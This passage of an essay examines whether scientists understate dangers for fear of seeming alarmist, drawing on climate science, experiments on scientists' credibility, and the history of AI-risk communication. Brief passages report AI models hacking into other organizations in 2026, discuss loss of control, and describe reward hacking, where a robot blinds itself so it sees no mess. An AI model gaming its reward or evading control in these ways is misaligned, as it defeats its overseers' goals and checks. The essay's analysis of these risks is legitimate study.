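Their main example was the "hiatus", a period of slower surface warming after 1998. Contrarians presented it as the end of global warming. Many climate scientists knew that warming had not ended, but they adopted the word and wrote papers to explain it. In the University of Bristol's *How climate science denial affects the scientific community*, Lewandowsky said that scientists who let their critics frame the discussion in this way "overstate uncertainty and under-communicate knowledge". He also told Inside Climate News, for *Climate Denial Takes a Toll on Scientists*, that hate mail and complaints to scientists' employers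 are common, and that knowing people will attack them as alarmists "adds to their reticence".

Richard Betts, who led research on climate impacts at Britain's Met Office, disputed this in a long critique. Lewandowsky replied in *Voices from the climate community on “seepage”*, published by Shaping Tomorrow's World. A simpler explanation for the papers on the hiatus is that climate scientists are interested in why temperatures rise faster in some decades than in others. Their use of the word “hiatus” is therefore better evidence of seepage than their choice of topic.

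### Reticence or missing physics

A projection can also be too low because the model behind it leaves something out. The most disputed case is the sea-level projection in the IPCC's 2007 report. In the years before it, glaciologists had seen parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet change much faster than their models allowed. According to Brysse and colleagues, the IPCC authors had at least four ways to deal with this: use the faulty models and explain the faults, publish several rough estimates side by side, present their figure as a probable minimum, or leave out any future speeding up of the ice. They chose the last option and projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, with a caveat about the omission.

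Experts can underestimate a danger without being timid. When scientists can't calculate a process, they often leave it out of the total, which in effect sets it to zero. If the process can only make things worse, the total will be too low. The RealClimate post similarly attributed the standard examples of reticence to a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. Temperature projections support this view. Temperature is at least as politically charged as sea level, so if fear of seeming alarmist lowered every projection, the temperature projections should also have been too low, but on the whole they weren't.

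But missing physics doesn't explain why the authors presented their figures as a range rather than a minimum. Several said in interviews that they had made the best judgement they could with the information they had. One, the glaciologist Richard Alley, had told Kerr that "we don't know enough to give an answer". That may well be true, but most readers don't study caveats. Hansen complained that journalists took the range as good news because it was lower than the 2001 range.

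There are clear cases of overstatement too. In the volume of its 2007 report on the impacts of climate change, the IPCC wrote that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the same rate. The date came from poor sources, and the IPCC admitted the mistake in 2010. Brysse and colleagues didn't include this error in their comparison because they concentrated on the physical science. One mistake can't refute the claim that experts tend to understate dangers, but it is some evidence against it, because such a dramatic prediction should have met the toughest scrutiny and was still published.

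The direction of past errors therefore can't show whether scientists were reticent or simply wrong. It would be better to test how they treat alarming results. If they are deliberately holding back, their anonymous estimates of the danger should be higher than their published ones, as in Kerr's imaginary secret ballot. If the bias is unconscious, the two estimates would agree, so an experiment would be needed. Journal editors could send reviewers two versions of the same paper with equally good data, one reporting an alarming result and the other a reassuring one. Reviewers who consistently asked for more evidence for the alarming version would be showing reticence, since ordinary error wouldn't produce that difference.

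### How a committee makes a warning milder

Brysse and colleagues suspected that reticence is stronger in groups than in individuals. They pointed out that some scientists published estimates of up to two metres of sea-level rise soon after the IPCC's 2007 report. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the highest of several individual estimates will usually exceed a group's range even if nobody is reticent. But the way the IPCC produces its reports does give good reasons to expect committees to understate danger.

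Bodies of experts tend to understate a danger partly because their reports have many authors, who disagree. A draft that all of them can accept will usually avoid the views at either extreme.

Group review can remove a blunt sentence even when no reviewer is especially cautious, and most of the reviewers may have liked it. Suppose thirty people review a draft and any one of them can strike out a sentence. If each reviewer independently has a 5% chance of striking out a blunt sentence and a 1% chance of striking out a mild one, the blunt sentence has a 21% chance of surviving and the mild one has a 74% chance.

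Finally, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The scientists can refuse changes that contradict the underlying chapters, but a government that dislikes a sentence can still hold out for a vaguer one.

Vetoes tend to make a report understate a danger, even though they also remove sentences that are too reassuring. One reason is that people who make a dramatic claim carry the burden of proof. Another is that when the strong sentences on both sides are cut, the reader gets a vague one or nothing at all, and can easily take silence about a danger as a sign that it is small.

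In return, the report gains authority, because a government that has approved a summary can't easily dismiss it later. Hansen accepted this trade-off and wrote that "reticence is fine for IPCC", but he wanted the US National Academy of Sciences to publish a plain-language report on the ice sheets as well.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio has described the panel behind the *International AI Safety Report* as "inspired by the IPCC", but its drafting rules are looser. Outside experts review early drafts. Then the government nominees, a group of senior advisers and representatives of industry and civil society comment on a consolidated version. For the 2026 edition, the reviewing companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to Bengio and colleagues, the nominees gave "technical feedback only" and the writers had "full discretion" over the content, so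 no government had a formal veto. The writers may still have anticipated objections from the governments that had asked for the report, but that would put less pressure on them than line-by-line approval.

Their wording on loss of control is restrained. The scenarios are "hypothesised", and "some experts give credence" to outcomes as severe as human extinction, while others find them implausible. Policymakers have to prepare for a risk whose "likelihood, nature, and timing remains unusually ambiguous". The section on loss of control doesn't give a probability.

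Bengio is more vivid when he speaks for himself. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he recalled realising that his grandchild might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. He listed human extinction among the possible results of losing control and called for precaution. In April 2026 he told a podcast interviewer that even a 1% chance of something going really wrong was unacceptable (80,000 Hours, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*). In September he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI (RTL Today, 2026, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*).

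Bengio's September statements are a poor test of whether he softened the report, because he spoke more strongly in response to new evidence. The report covered evidence only up to December 2025, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models were not known to have hacked into other organizations until the following July. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) called the recent incidents "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI".

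His statements closer to the report's publication in February are more useful, and on likelihood they hardly differ from the report. In the 2025 talk he said of the catastrophic scenarios that "we don't know the probability". In January 2026 he was more hopeful than he had been three years earlier, when he felt "desperate", according to Fortune (2026). In the April interview he said that people using AI to concentrate power was probably a more likely outcome than loss of control, because he now saw a technical way to prevent loss of control. He differs from the report mainly in arguing for precaution in his own name. The report makes no policy recommendations and carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the chair's views.

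The contributors also disagreed with one another. The writing group included David Duvenaud, who has co-written an argument that people could gradually lose control of their societies to AI, and Sayash Kapoor. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, one of the senior advisers, have argued together that AI is better understood as a normal technology. This group could hardly have agreed on a probability of extinction. "Experts disagree" was true, and it was probably the strongest statement they could all accept.

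Real disagreement therefore explains the wording on likelihood better than reticence does. Reticence more plausibly explains what the writers left out. They could have reported the distribution of opinion without endorsing any estimate, for example by citing the 2023 survey of AI researchers with the 5% median. Without a figure like that, a policymaker can't tell whether "some experts" means a few outliers or a large part of the field. The writers may have thought such surveys too unreliable to include, which would be a legitimate reason to omit them. Earlier drafts and reviewers' comments would help show whether anyone asked for milder language.

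A slow review process also makes a report go out of date. When Veiga quoted the phrase "unusually ambiguous" in September, alongside news of models hacking into other organizations, the evidence behind the phrase was nine months old. Bengio and colleagues had themselves reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. When a danger grows that quickly, even a candid assessment can understate it by the time people read it.

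### False alarms and underreporting

AI researchers were citing the climate finding by 2020. That year, Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* listed ways in which poor communication could stop people from dealing with an extinction risk from AI. One was alarmism, because people might stop listening if too many concerns turned out to be unreasonable. Another was politicization, where ARCHES cited Brysse and her colleagues for the claim that climate scientists may underreport risks "so as to avoid seeming alarmist". This wording makes fear more central than it was in Brysse's paper, which put more weight on scientists' own values.

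Critch and Krueger also worried that science fiction would make the subject hard to take seriously, and noted in their preface that sensational media coverage had already deterred some academics. They wanted someone to measure whether AI researchers felt comfortable saying honestly, to each other and to the public, what they thought AI might do.

One false alarm can lead to years of underreporting. In January 1992, NASA scientists found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic, and in February they warned that an ozone hole could open there that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. As Brysse and colleagues recount, the *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a government scientist at another agency compared the affair to Chicken Little. NASA became more careful, and a spokesman said the agency would not put out another press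 release "until we have a complete story to tell". Yet the chemistry had been sound, and in 2011 a hole comparable to some of those over Antarctica did open over the Arctic.

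## What an alarming statement costs the person who makes it

NASA presumably grew more cautious after the missing ozone hole because its staff expected the public to trust them less. The fear of seeming alarmist rests on several such guesses about how audiences behave. Scientists also expect to lose credibility if they recommend a policy, show fear or admit uncertainty.

The introduction to *Controversy matters* (2017) noted that both sides in the argument over advocacy by scientists relied more on assumption and anecdote than on evidence. Researchers have now tested most of these assumptions, usually on members of the public and using statements about climate change, the weather or official statistics. They mostly found little or no harm to the speaker. But a few of the exceptions arose in situations that look a lot like that of people who warn about AI.

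### Scientists who tell people what to do

In the summer of 2014, a team led by John Kotcher at George Mason University invented a climate scientist named Dr Dave Wilson. They asked American adults to read his biography and a Facebook post promoting an interview he had given. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reported a nationally representative sample of 1,235 people. The team wrote six versions of the post, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*. In the mildest, Wilson reported a recent finding, such as atmospheric carbon dioxide passing 400 parts per million. In stronger versions, he called for action without saying what kind, or recommended a particular policy.

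One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* that readers found Wilson about as credible when he called for action as when he described evidence. This was true even when he called for cutting emissions from coal power plants. He lost credibility only when he argued for building more nuclear power plants, and Eos reported that the loss was slight. The team suspected that readers were reacting to nuclear power, not to advocacy itself. If the same is true of AI, signing the pause letter was riskier than signing the one-sentence statement on extinction, because the letter backed a specific and disputed policy.

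The experiment tested a mild case. People read a post about an interview, not the interview itself, and Wilson said nothing partisan. He was also an older white man, which matches the stereotype of a scientist and may have given him more freedom to speak out. Conservatives found him less credible whether or not he advocated anything.

*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026), a Dutch study, used the same credibility scale a decade later. The scale averages nine ratings of a scientist's competence, integrity and goodwill. In the study, 996 people read an article by a fictional professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. About half read a neutral version. The others read one in which he urged everyone to get rid of their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Readers rated the advocate higher, but by 0.2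 of a point at most, since the average scores in all the groups were between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7.

Few people have strong feelings about garden tiles, and the scores were already so high that they had little room to rise. The advocate's article was also more personal, so readers may have warmed to the man who dug up his own garden rather than to his advice. The audience was also slightly split, with readers who were less worried about climate change tending to find the advocate less credible than the neutral professor. That split would matter more on a divisive subject.

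van Sebille and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by Cologna and colleagues, in which 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans thought climate scientists should advocate specific climate policies. A scientist who did so seemed less objective to them, but no less honest or trustworthy.

People who warn of extinction worry more about sounding afraid than about recommending a policy. *Narratives of hope and concern* (van Eck and van der Meer, 2025) gave 882 Americans a blog post by a fictional Professor Wilson. In the pessimistic version, he wrote that he was "extremely scared" because society would find it so hard to change. In others, he was hopeful or showed no emotion. He also either told a story about his family in a heat wave or gave the facts. Neither emotion nor the personal story significantly reduced his credibility. With roughly 290 readers for each emotional tone, the experiment could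 have missed a small drop in credibility but would probably have detected a large one. The best results came when the tone matched the story, so a frightened scientist may do better if he explains what frightened him.

### Activists, hypocrites and partisans

Activism is riskier for a scientist's credibility, at least in some experiments. *Navigating the Credibility Risks of Environmental Scientists' Activism* reports two studies in which people read profiles of climate scientists. In the first, 491 participants judged a scientist who did conventional activism slightly less competent and more hypocritical than one who did public science communication, but no less persuasive. In the second, 636 participants compared a scientist who had engaged in civil disobedience with one who only taught and did research. They again rated the activist less competent and more hypocritical, and this time they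 also lost some trust in the activist's field.

Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), however, found in *Out of the labs and into the streets* that scientists who joined protests kept their credibility with the public, as did environmental scientists in general. The two papers may be less contradictory than they look, since people can think a scientist a bit less competent and still find her credible overall. It is still too early to conclude that protesting poses no risk to a scientist's reputation.

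Van Sebille and colleagues cite work by Attari and colleagues showing that climate scientists lose a great deal of credibility, and also lose support for the policies they recommend, when people learn that their own carbon footprint is large. This finding should worry AI executives, because Goudarzi's question, why AI companies keep improving a technology they fear, comes close to the same charge of hypocrisy. If the finding carries over, people would probably listen more readily to someone like Jacob Coxon, who gave up a job at Anthropic, than to an executive who gives the same warning and keeps building.

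Party politics does the clearest damage to a scientist's credibility. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) showed 1,700 Americans profiles of fictional academics whose social media posts, based on real ones, revealed their politics. Respondents found a strong Republican 39% less credible than a neutral scientist, and a strong Democrat 11% less credible. The losses were 9% for a moderate Republican and 7% for a moderate Democrat. The results held up with another 2,000 Americans.

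Audiences can come to hear a warning about AI as a declaration of party loyalty, even though it isn't one. In a further experiment, Alabrese and colleagues found that an economist could lose credibility with Republicans just by sharing politically charged research that conflicted with their views. If AI safety became one party's cause, a researcher with no party politics might lose some credibility in the same way.

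The economists also surveyed 128 scientists, who expected the penalty to be larger than it was. This is the most direct evidence here that scientists overestimate the penalty for speaking up, but the sample was small and the survey concerned political opinions, so it is weak evidence that AI researchers make the same mistake about warnings of extinction. Many of the scientists also said they hesitated to share their political views online, as one would expect if an exaggerated fear were keeping people quiet.

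### Warnings that come to nothing

The cry-wolf effect is people's tendency to respond less to warnings after earlier ones were followed by no harm. For a long time, researchers found little evidence of it. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) looked for it in American records of tornado casualties from 1986 onwards. The false-alarm ratio, which is the share of tornado warnings not followed by a tornado, is higher in some parts of the country than in others. The paper used regression to separate the ratio's influence from that of other factors, and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher.

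They measured deaths and injuries, which matter much more than answers on a seven-point scale. But they did not directly observe people ignoring sirens, and places with many false alarms could differ from other places in some way that the regression missed. The case for a cry-wolf effect is therefore stronger with experimental evidence as well.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, ran a controlled experiment on the cry-wolf effect. For each night, participants used a forecast of the overnight low and advice from a decision aid to decide whether to salt a town's roads or risk leaving them untreated. The experimenters varied how often the advice to salt turned out to be unnecessary. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, there were 354 participants and the cry-wolf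 effect was significant but moderate in size. The researchers knew of no earlier controlled experiment that had found the effect in decisions about the weather.

PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) reported a partial remedy: people were more likely to trust and follow a warning that included a probability.

Some arithmetic shows why this might work. Suppose the aid recommends salting on five nights, and none of them freezes. If the aid had given a 30% chance of frost each time, five mild nights would be unremarkable, since the chance of that is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%. But a listener who hears only "salt the roads tonight" may take it to mean that frost is 90% likely. The chance of five mild nights would then be 1 in 100,000, and the listener would reasonably conclude that the aid is broken, even though the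 forecasts were equally good in both cases.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to AI. People under a tornado warning soon find out whether a tornado came, but a warning about the next decade can't be shown false until the decade is over. Most people who hear that AI might kill them also don't have to do anything burdensome in response, so they have less reason to resent a false alarm. But listeners may count a warning as false long before its time is up. Someone who thought the warnings of 2023 were about the models of 2023 has since seen many stronger models released without a catastrophe.

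Evan Hubinger's "above 10% within the next decade" is harder to mistake for a failed prediction than a bare statement that AI could kill everyone, because it gives a probability and a date. Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of past days, but nobody can do that for extinction. Anyone who gives a number to avoid raising a false alarm is therefore open to the complaint that Shendruk made about Hubinger's.

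### Admitting that one isn't sure

Many experts fear that people will think them incompetent if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and then on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, the tigers left in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the official estimate, for example that 1,484,000 people were out of work. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read instead that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages across the three topics were as follows:

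| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The estimate with a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Only the sentence caused a statistically significant loss of trust. Across all four experiments combined, the researchers found that such a sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) and trust in the source by 0.21. A range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and made practically no difference to trust in the source.

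In a study on the BBC website, 1,531 readers saw a news story that gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as the estimate with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers who saw the range noticed the uncertainty, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. Nearly three quarters of the sample were men, and most had a degree.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same result for COVID-19 statistics, with 10,519 participants. Giving a range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it did not reduce trust in the source.

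Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a sentence admitting uncertainty does more damage than a numerical range because the range's precision makes the admission look less like incompetence. Another explanation may be that "somewhat higher or lower" tells people less than a range does, in which case they are right to trust the number less. But in the second experiment, people who saw ranges half or twice the original width did not find the number noticeably more or less uncertain, which counts against a purely rational explanation.

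Taken at face value, the British experiments favour giving a numerical range over hedging in words. The *International AI Safety Report* gave no figure for the likelihood of losing control, whereas Dario Amodei has given a range for the chance of catastrophe. But the experiments dealt with facts about the present, and the researchers acknowledge that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to cope with. The unemployment range they tested also came from a survey with a known margin of error, while Amodei's came from his own judgement. No version in any of the experiments significantly increased trust, so candour about uncertainty at best left trust unchanged.

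### Frightening people into action

A speaker may accept some loss of standing if the warning makes people act. Health researchers have spent decades studying fear appeals, which are messages that describe a serious threat and recommend a way to reduce it. They still disagree about whether these messages work. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, supporters say fear improves attitudes, intentions and behaviour, while opponents say it makes people defensive and works only in rare cases. The American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, but the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

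Some of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved people's attitudes to vaccination and their intentions to get vaccinated. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, people saw a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and the two groups were equally likely to get the vaccine. Saying you will get vaccinated is much easier than doing it, so although one study can't settle the matter, it is a reason to be careful with the other 53.

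The most useful idea in this literature is that frightened people need an action they can take. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains the theory, called the extended parallel process model. Someone who hears about a threat asks whether the recommended action works and whether she can take it. If she decides both are true, she tries to control the danger, for instance by making an appointment. If not, she tries to control her fear, and may avoid the subject, play down the threat or reject the message.

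Warnings of AI extinction fit this theory well. A smoker can quit, but a nurse or a bus driver who reads that AI may kill her family has no comparable remedy, and neither the extinction statement nor the pause letter offered one. The theory predicts that some readers will cope by deciding that the signatories are cranks, so the signatories would lose credibility even if they were right. A message that also asks the reader to do something she can do, such as writing to her representative, might work better. But unlike a vaccine, which protects the person who takes it, one letter to a politician hardly changes anyone's chance of surviving an AI catastrophe.

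### What AI headlines did to readers

Critics of extinction warnings often say that they distract people from harms AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were British and the rest American. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and their opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*. Each participant saw either no headlines or five on one subject, which was AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits.

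The existential headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, it was 0.31, but this was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so at the usual 5% threshold about three would look true by chance even if all were false.

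The experiments showed no consistent sign that existential headlines distracted readers from AI's immediate harms. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 on the five-point scale. The one hint in the critics' favour came from the second experiment, where readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale. That result just missed significance after correction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

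Neither researcher appears to have had a stake in defending extinction warnings. Hoes referred to "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, and *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reasonably argued that any bias would have been against such warnings.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the result is evidence against distraction in individual readers, but points out that it doesn't apply to institutions. A reader can worry about both bias and extinction without worrying less about either, but a ministry that can fund only one new team or a newspaper with one free page has to choose between them.

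These experiments also provide little evidence about how much giving a warning harms the person who gives it. Participants read headlines and rated dangers, and the published results do not include ratings of the people who gave the warnings. The headlines date from 2024, before the hacking incidents of 2026. Readers today might find them more believable, or be tired of them.

Polls at least show that an AI company doesn't start with Professor Wilson's advantages. *The guarded engagement loop* cites a survey by Bentley University and the polling firm Gallup, neither of which sells AI models. In that survey, more Americans saw AI as harmful than as beneficial, and most had little trust in businesses to use it responsibly. Every group rated the fictional Dutch professor's credibility above 5 out of 7 on average, so he could lose some and still be credible. A company that people already distrust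 has less room for such a loss. But people who already think AI does more harm than good are unlikely to be shocked when somebody calls it dangerous.

### Officials, journalists, investors and peers

Almost everyone in these experiments was judging a stranger, and neither had any power over the other. AI organizations mostly worry about people who can cut a budget, refuse a meeting, sell shares or reject a paper.

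Journalists are the only one of these groups for which we have a direct measurement. Alabrese and colleagues showed their invented academics to 135 journalists from several countries. The journalists found Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and were 40% less likely to include their opinion pieces in a newsletter. For Democratic scientists the drops were 5% and 2%, which are indistinguishable from zero, and the sample contained many liberals. So journalists can be harsher than the public, depending on the speaker's apparent politics. *The guarded engagement loop* notes that negative headlines attract more readers, which also gives journalists a reason to welcome alarm. A reporter may therefore quote a researcher's frightening statement and still think less of her for it.

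*Advocacy*, which draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear of losing credibility with the public from the fear that colleagues will doubt one's ability to produce objective knowledge. The public in Cologna's study went on trusting the scientist despite a loss of objectivity. Colleagues may be less forgiving, since they have to judge each other's objectivity when they review papers and grant applications. A public warning could therefore damage a scientist's career even if surveys show little loss of public trust.

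*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports what local officials thought about AI in 2022 and 2023, but an official's opinion of AI doesn't show what she thinks of a scientist who tells her it might kill everyone. Investors are even harder to compare with the people in these experiments, because they may believe a warning and sell their shares for that reason.

Averages can also hide the loss that matters most. Suppose a warning annoys 5% of an audience so much that they rate the speaker two points lower on a seven-point scale, while everyone else's ratings stay the same. The average falls by only 0.1, which an experiment the size of the Dutch one would probably not detect. That loss is trivial for a scientist addressing the whole country, but it could be disastrous for a government institute if the minister is among the 5%.

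The 1,235 members of the public surveyed saw Dr Wilson's post once, with no rival expert calling him a crank and no lobbyist writing to his employer. Ben Santer and James Hansen had a different experience, and a survey of the public could not have shown how the Department of Energy would react to Hansen's work.

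## Softened language among researchers, government institutes and funders

James Hansen gave a blunt warning, and officials then turned against his work. Most of the researchers, funders and officials who have written about catastrophic risk from AI chose gentler words, and several recorded how they chose them. It is harder to find out whether they were more worried than their writing suggested, and without knowing that, nobody can tell whether they softened their views or sincerely held moderate ones.

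### Reassurance from Asilomar

AAAI convened the panel that met at Asilomar in February 2009 partly to address the "myths and potential realities" of anxieties about AI and the long-term future. That August, Horvitz and Selman (2009) gave an interim account of the panel's conclusions in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The members who had looked at loss of control suggested telling people and organizations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. They also wanted to turn attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

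Directing people to a nearer hazard softens a warning only if the speaker privately expects worse, and the panelists apparently didn't. They knew their own field, and its progress had disappointed many of the people in it. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from January 2015, Selman recalled that warnings in 2009 had come from outside AI and "were felt to be too alarmist". He added that many AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were starting to make sense of images. Growing more worried as the evidence changed is consistent with their earlier doubts being sincere. This is one chairman's recollection after six years, but he had little reason to invent it.

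The panelists also raised some dangers before there was any sign of them. A second group warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malicious software that learned about its victims, although the chairs knew of no such attempt.

The report's weak point is its confidence. Some panelists wanted more research to define an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, and Horvitz and Selman expected technical work to clarify how likely one was. Yet the panel was ready to reassure the public about the likelihood before anyone had done that work. This was premature by Huw Price's standard, which demands a great deal of evidence before anyone dismisses a possible catastrophe. The panel was overconfident, but there is almost no evidence that its members were hiding a darker view for fear of seeming alarmist. If anything, they thought other people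 were the alarmists, which can't have encouraged any worried colleague to speak up.

### A mild letter and its headlines

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought together about 70 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical of the danger, for a conference on AI safety in San Juan, Puerto Rico. It didn't tell the press about the event. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission, so that people would be candid. Selman, Nick Bostrom, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, spoke in a session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

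The secrecy suggests that the organisers thought candour might harm the participants, though many conferences have such rules. The rules protect a sceptic who thinks Bostrom is talking nonsense as well as a professor who secretly agrees with him. The institute later posted many of the speakers' slides, including Selman's.

The open letter from the conference, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), appeared on 11 January. It recommended research on how to reap the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Its most pointed sentence was probably "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter mentioned the possible eradication of disease and poverty, but not extinction or loss of control, though a longer companion document included a section on superintelligence.

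Some of the signatories had been much blunter elsewhere. In a 2014 article, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote that the long-term impact of AI "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) pointed out that all four had also signed this "rather modest letter". Tegmark was a founder of the Future of Life Institute and the letter's contact person, so at least one of the people behind the letter had publicly expressed more alarm than it conveyed.

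Selman, who contributed to the letter, thought its tone was about right. In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he said it was meant to calm the hysteria in the press while raising near-term concerns. He said one could worry about an AI takeover, but "it's not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, told the magazine that they had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people.

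These statements are good evidence that concern about alarm shaped the letter, because Selman and Krakovna made them within days of its release. But the statements don't show that everyone involved was softening a private belief. Selman wanted to correct what he saw as exaggeration. Tegmark may have accepted mild wording because the letter needed signatures from people who disagreed with him. Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, both sceptical of talk about AI takeover, signed it alongside Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction. The four would not all have signed a letter that said much about extinction.

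The letter's mild wording did little to control the coverage. CNET's story, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", although it put such a machine decades away. BBC News ran the headline *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, which was wrong, since the letter called for more research. In an essay for Live Science, the computer scientist Michael Littman (2015) complained about a new round of "harrowing headlines" and quoted one about an "ominous warning" from top scientists. Some outlets did better. *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), for example, fairly summarized what the signatories had asked for.

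Popular Science accused the outlets with the most misleading headlines about the letter of lying to their readers. It then had to add an update, because Musk had announced $10 million for research grants that the institute would administer and had said in a video that one could construct scenarios in which human civilization does not recover. The frightening headlines had misreported the letter, but they were closer than the letter to what some of its signatories believed.

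Yoshua Bengio, who also signed, was on the other side of the argument at the time. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (March 2015), he worried that extreme claims would confuse the public and could turn away investors and students. He also feared that "crazy people" who believed them might attack AI researchers. A researcher who privately worried about extinction would have had to consider the same consequences, along with the likely reaction of colleagues who agreed with Bengio.

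### Vases, mops and superintelligence

Selman had said he was less worried about rebellious machines than about systems that reach their goals in ways nobody anticipated. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this kind of concern into a research agenda. Dario Amodei was then at Google Brain, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. The paper's running example is an imaginary robot that cleans offices, and it can go wrong in five ways:

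- Negative side effects: it knocks over a vase because its goal doesn't mention vases.
- Reward hacking: it gets its reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: its owners can't check every decision, so it throws away something they wanted.
- Safe exploration: it tries out a new cleaning method by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: it learned to clean offices, and what it learned is dangerous on a factory floor.

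In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues mentioned the public debate about superintelligent machines with badly specified goals but set it aside. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could lead to speculative discussions "that lack precision". They expected AI to be "overwhelmingly beneficial for humanity". Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in a post titled *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative".

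On a straightforward reading, this was good scientific practice. In 2016 a researcher could build a program that cheated on its reward, try a remedy and see whether it worked, but nobody could run an experiment on a superintelligence. Amodei gave this reason that August in a podcast interview (Conn (2016), in *Transcript*), stressing the value of an "empirical feedback loop". He also argued that the robot's faults and the extreme scenarios were the same problem at different scales. If a system more powerful than people had these faults, he said, "that's how you get to some of the scenarios that Bostrom is describing".

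Earlier, less public remarks by two of the authors mostly support this reading. In October 2013, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt had a long discussion with Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that later chose to speak very bluntly about extinction. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Amodei was "skeptical" that an AI built on opaque perception methods would necessarily be dangerous, and Steinhardt doubted that safety had to be built in from the ground up. Nobody from MIRI would have thought less of them for sounding more alarmed, so their moderation suggests that they had real doubts.

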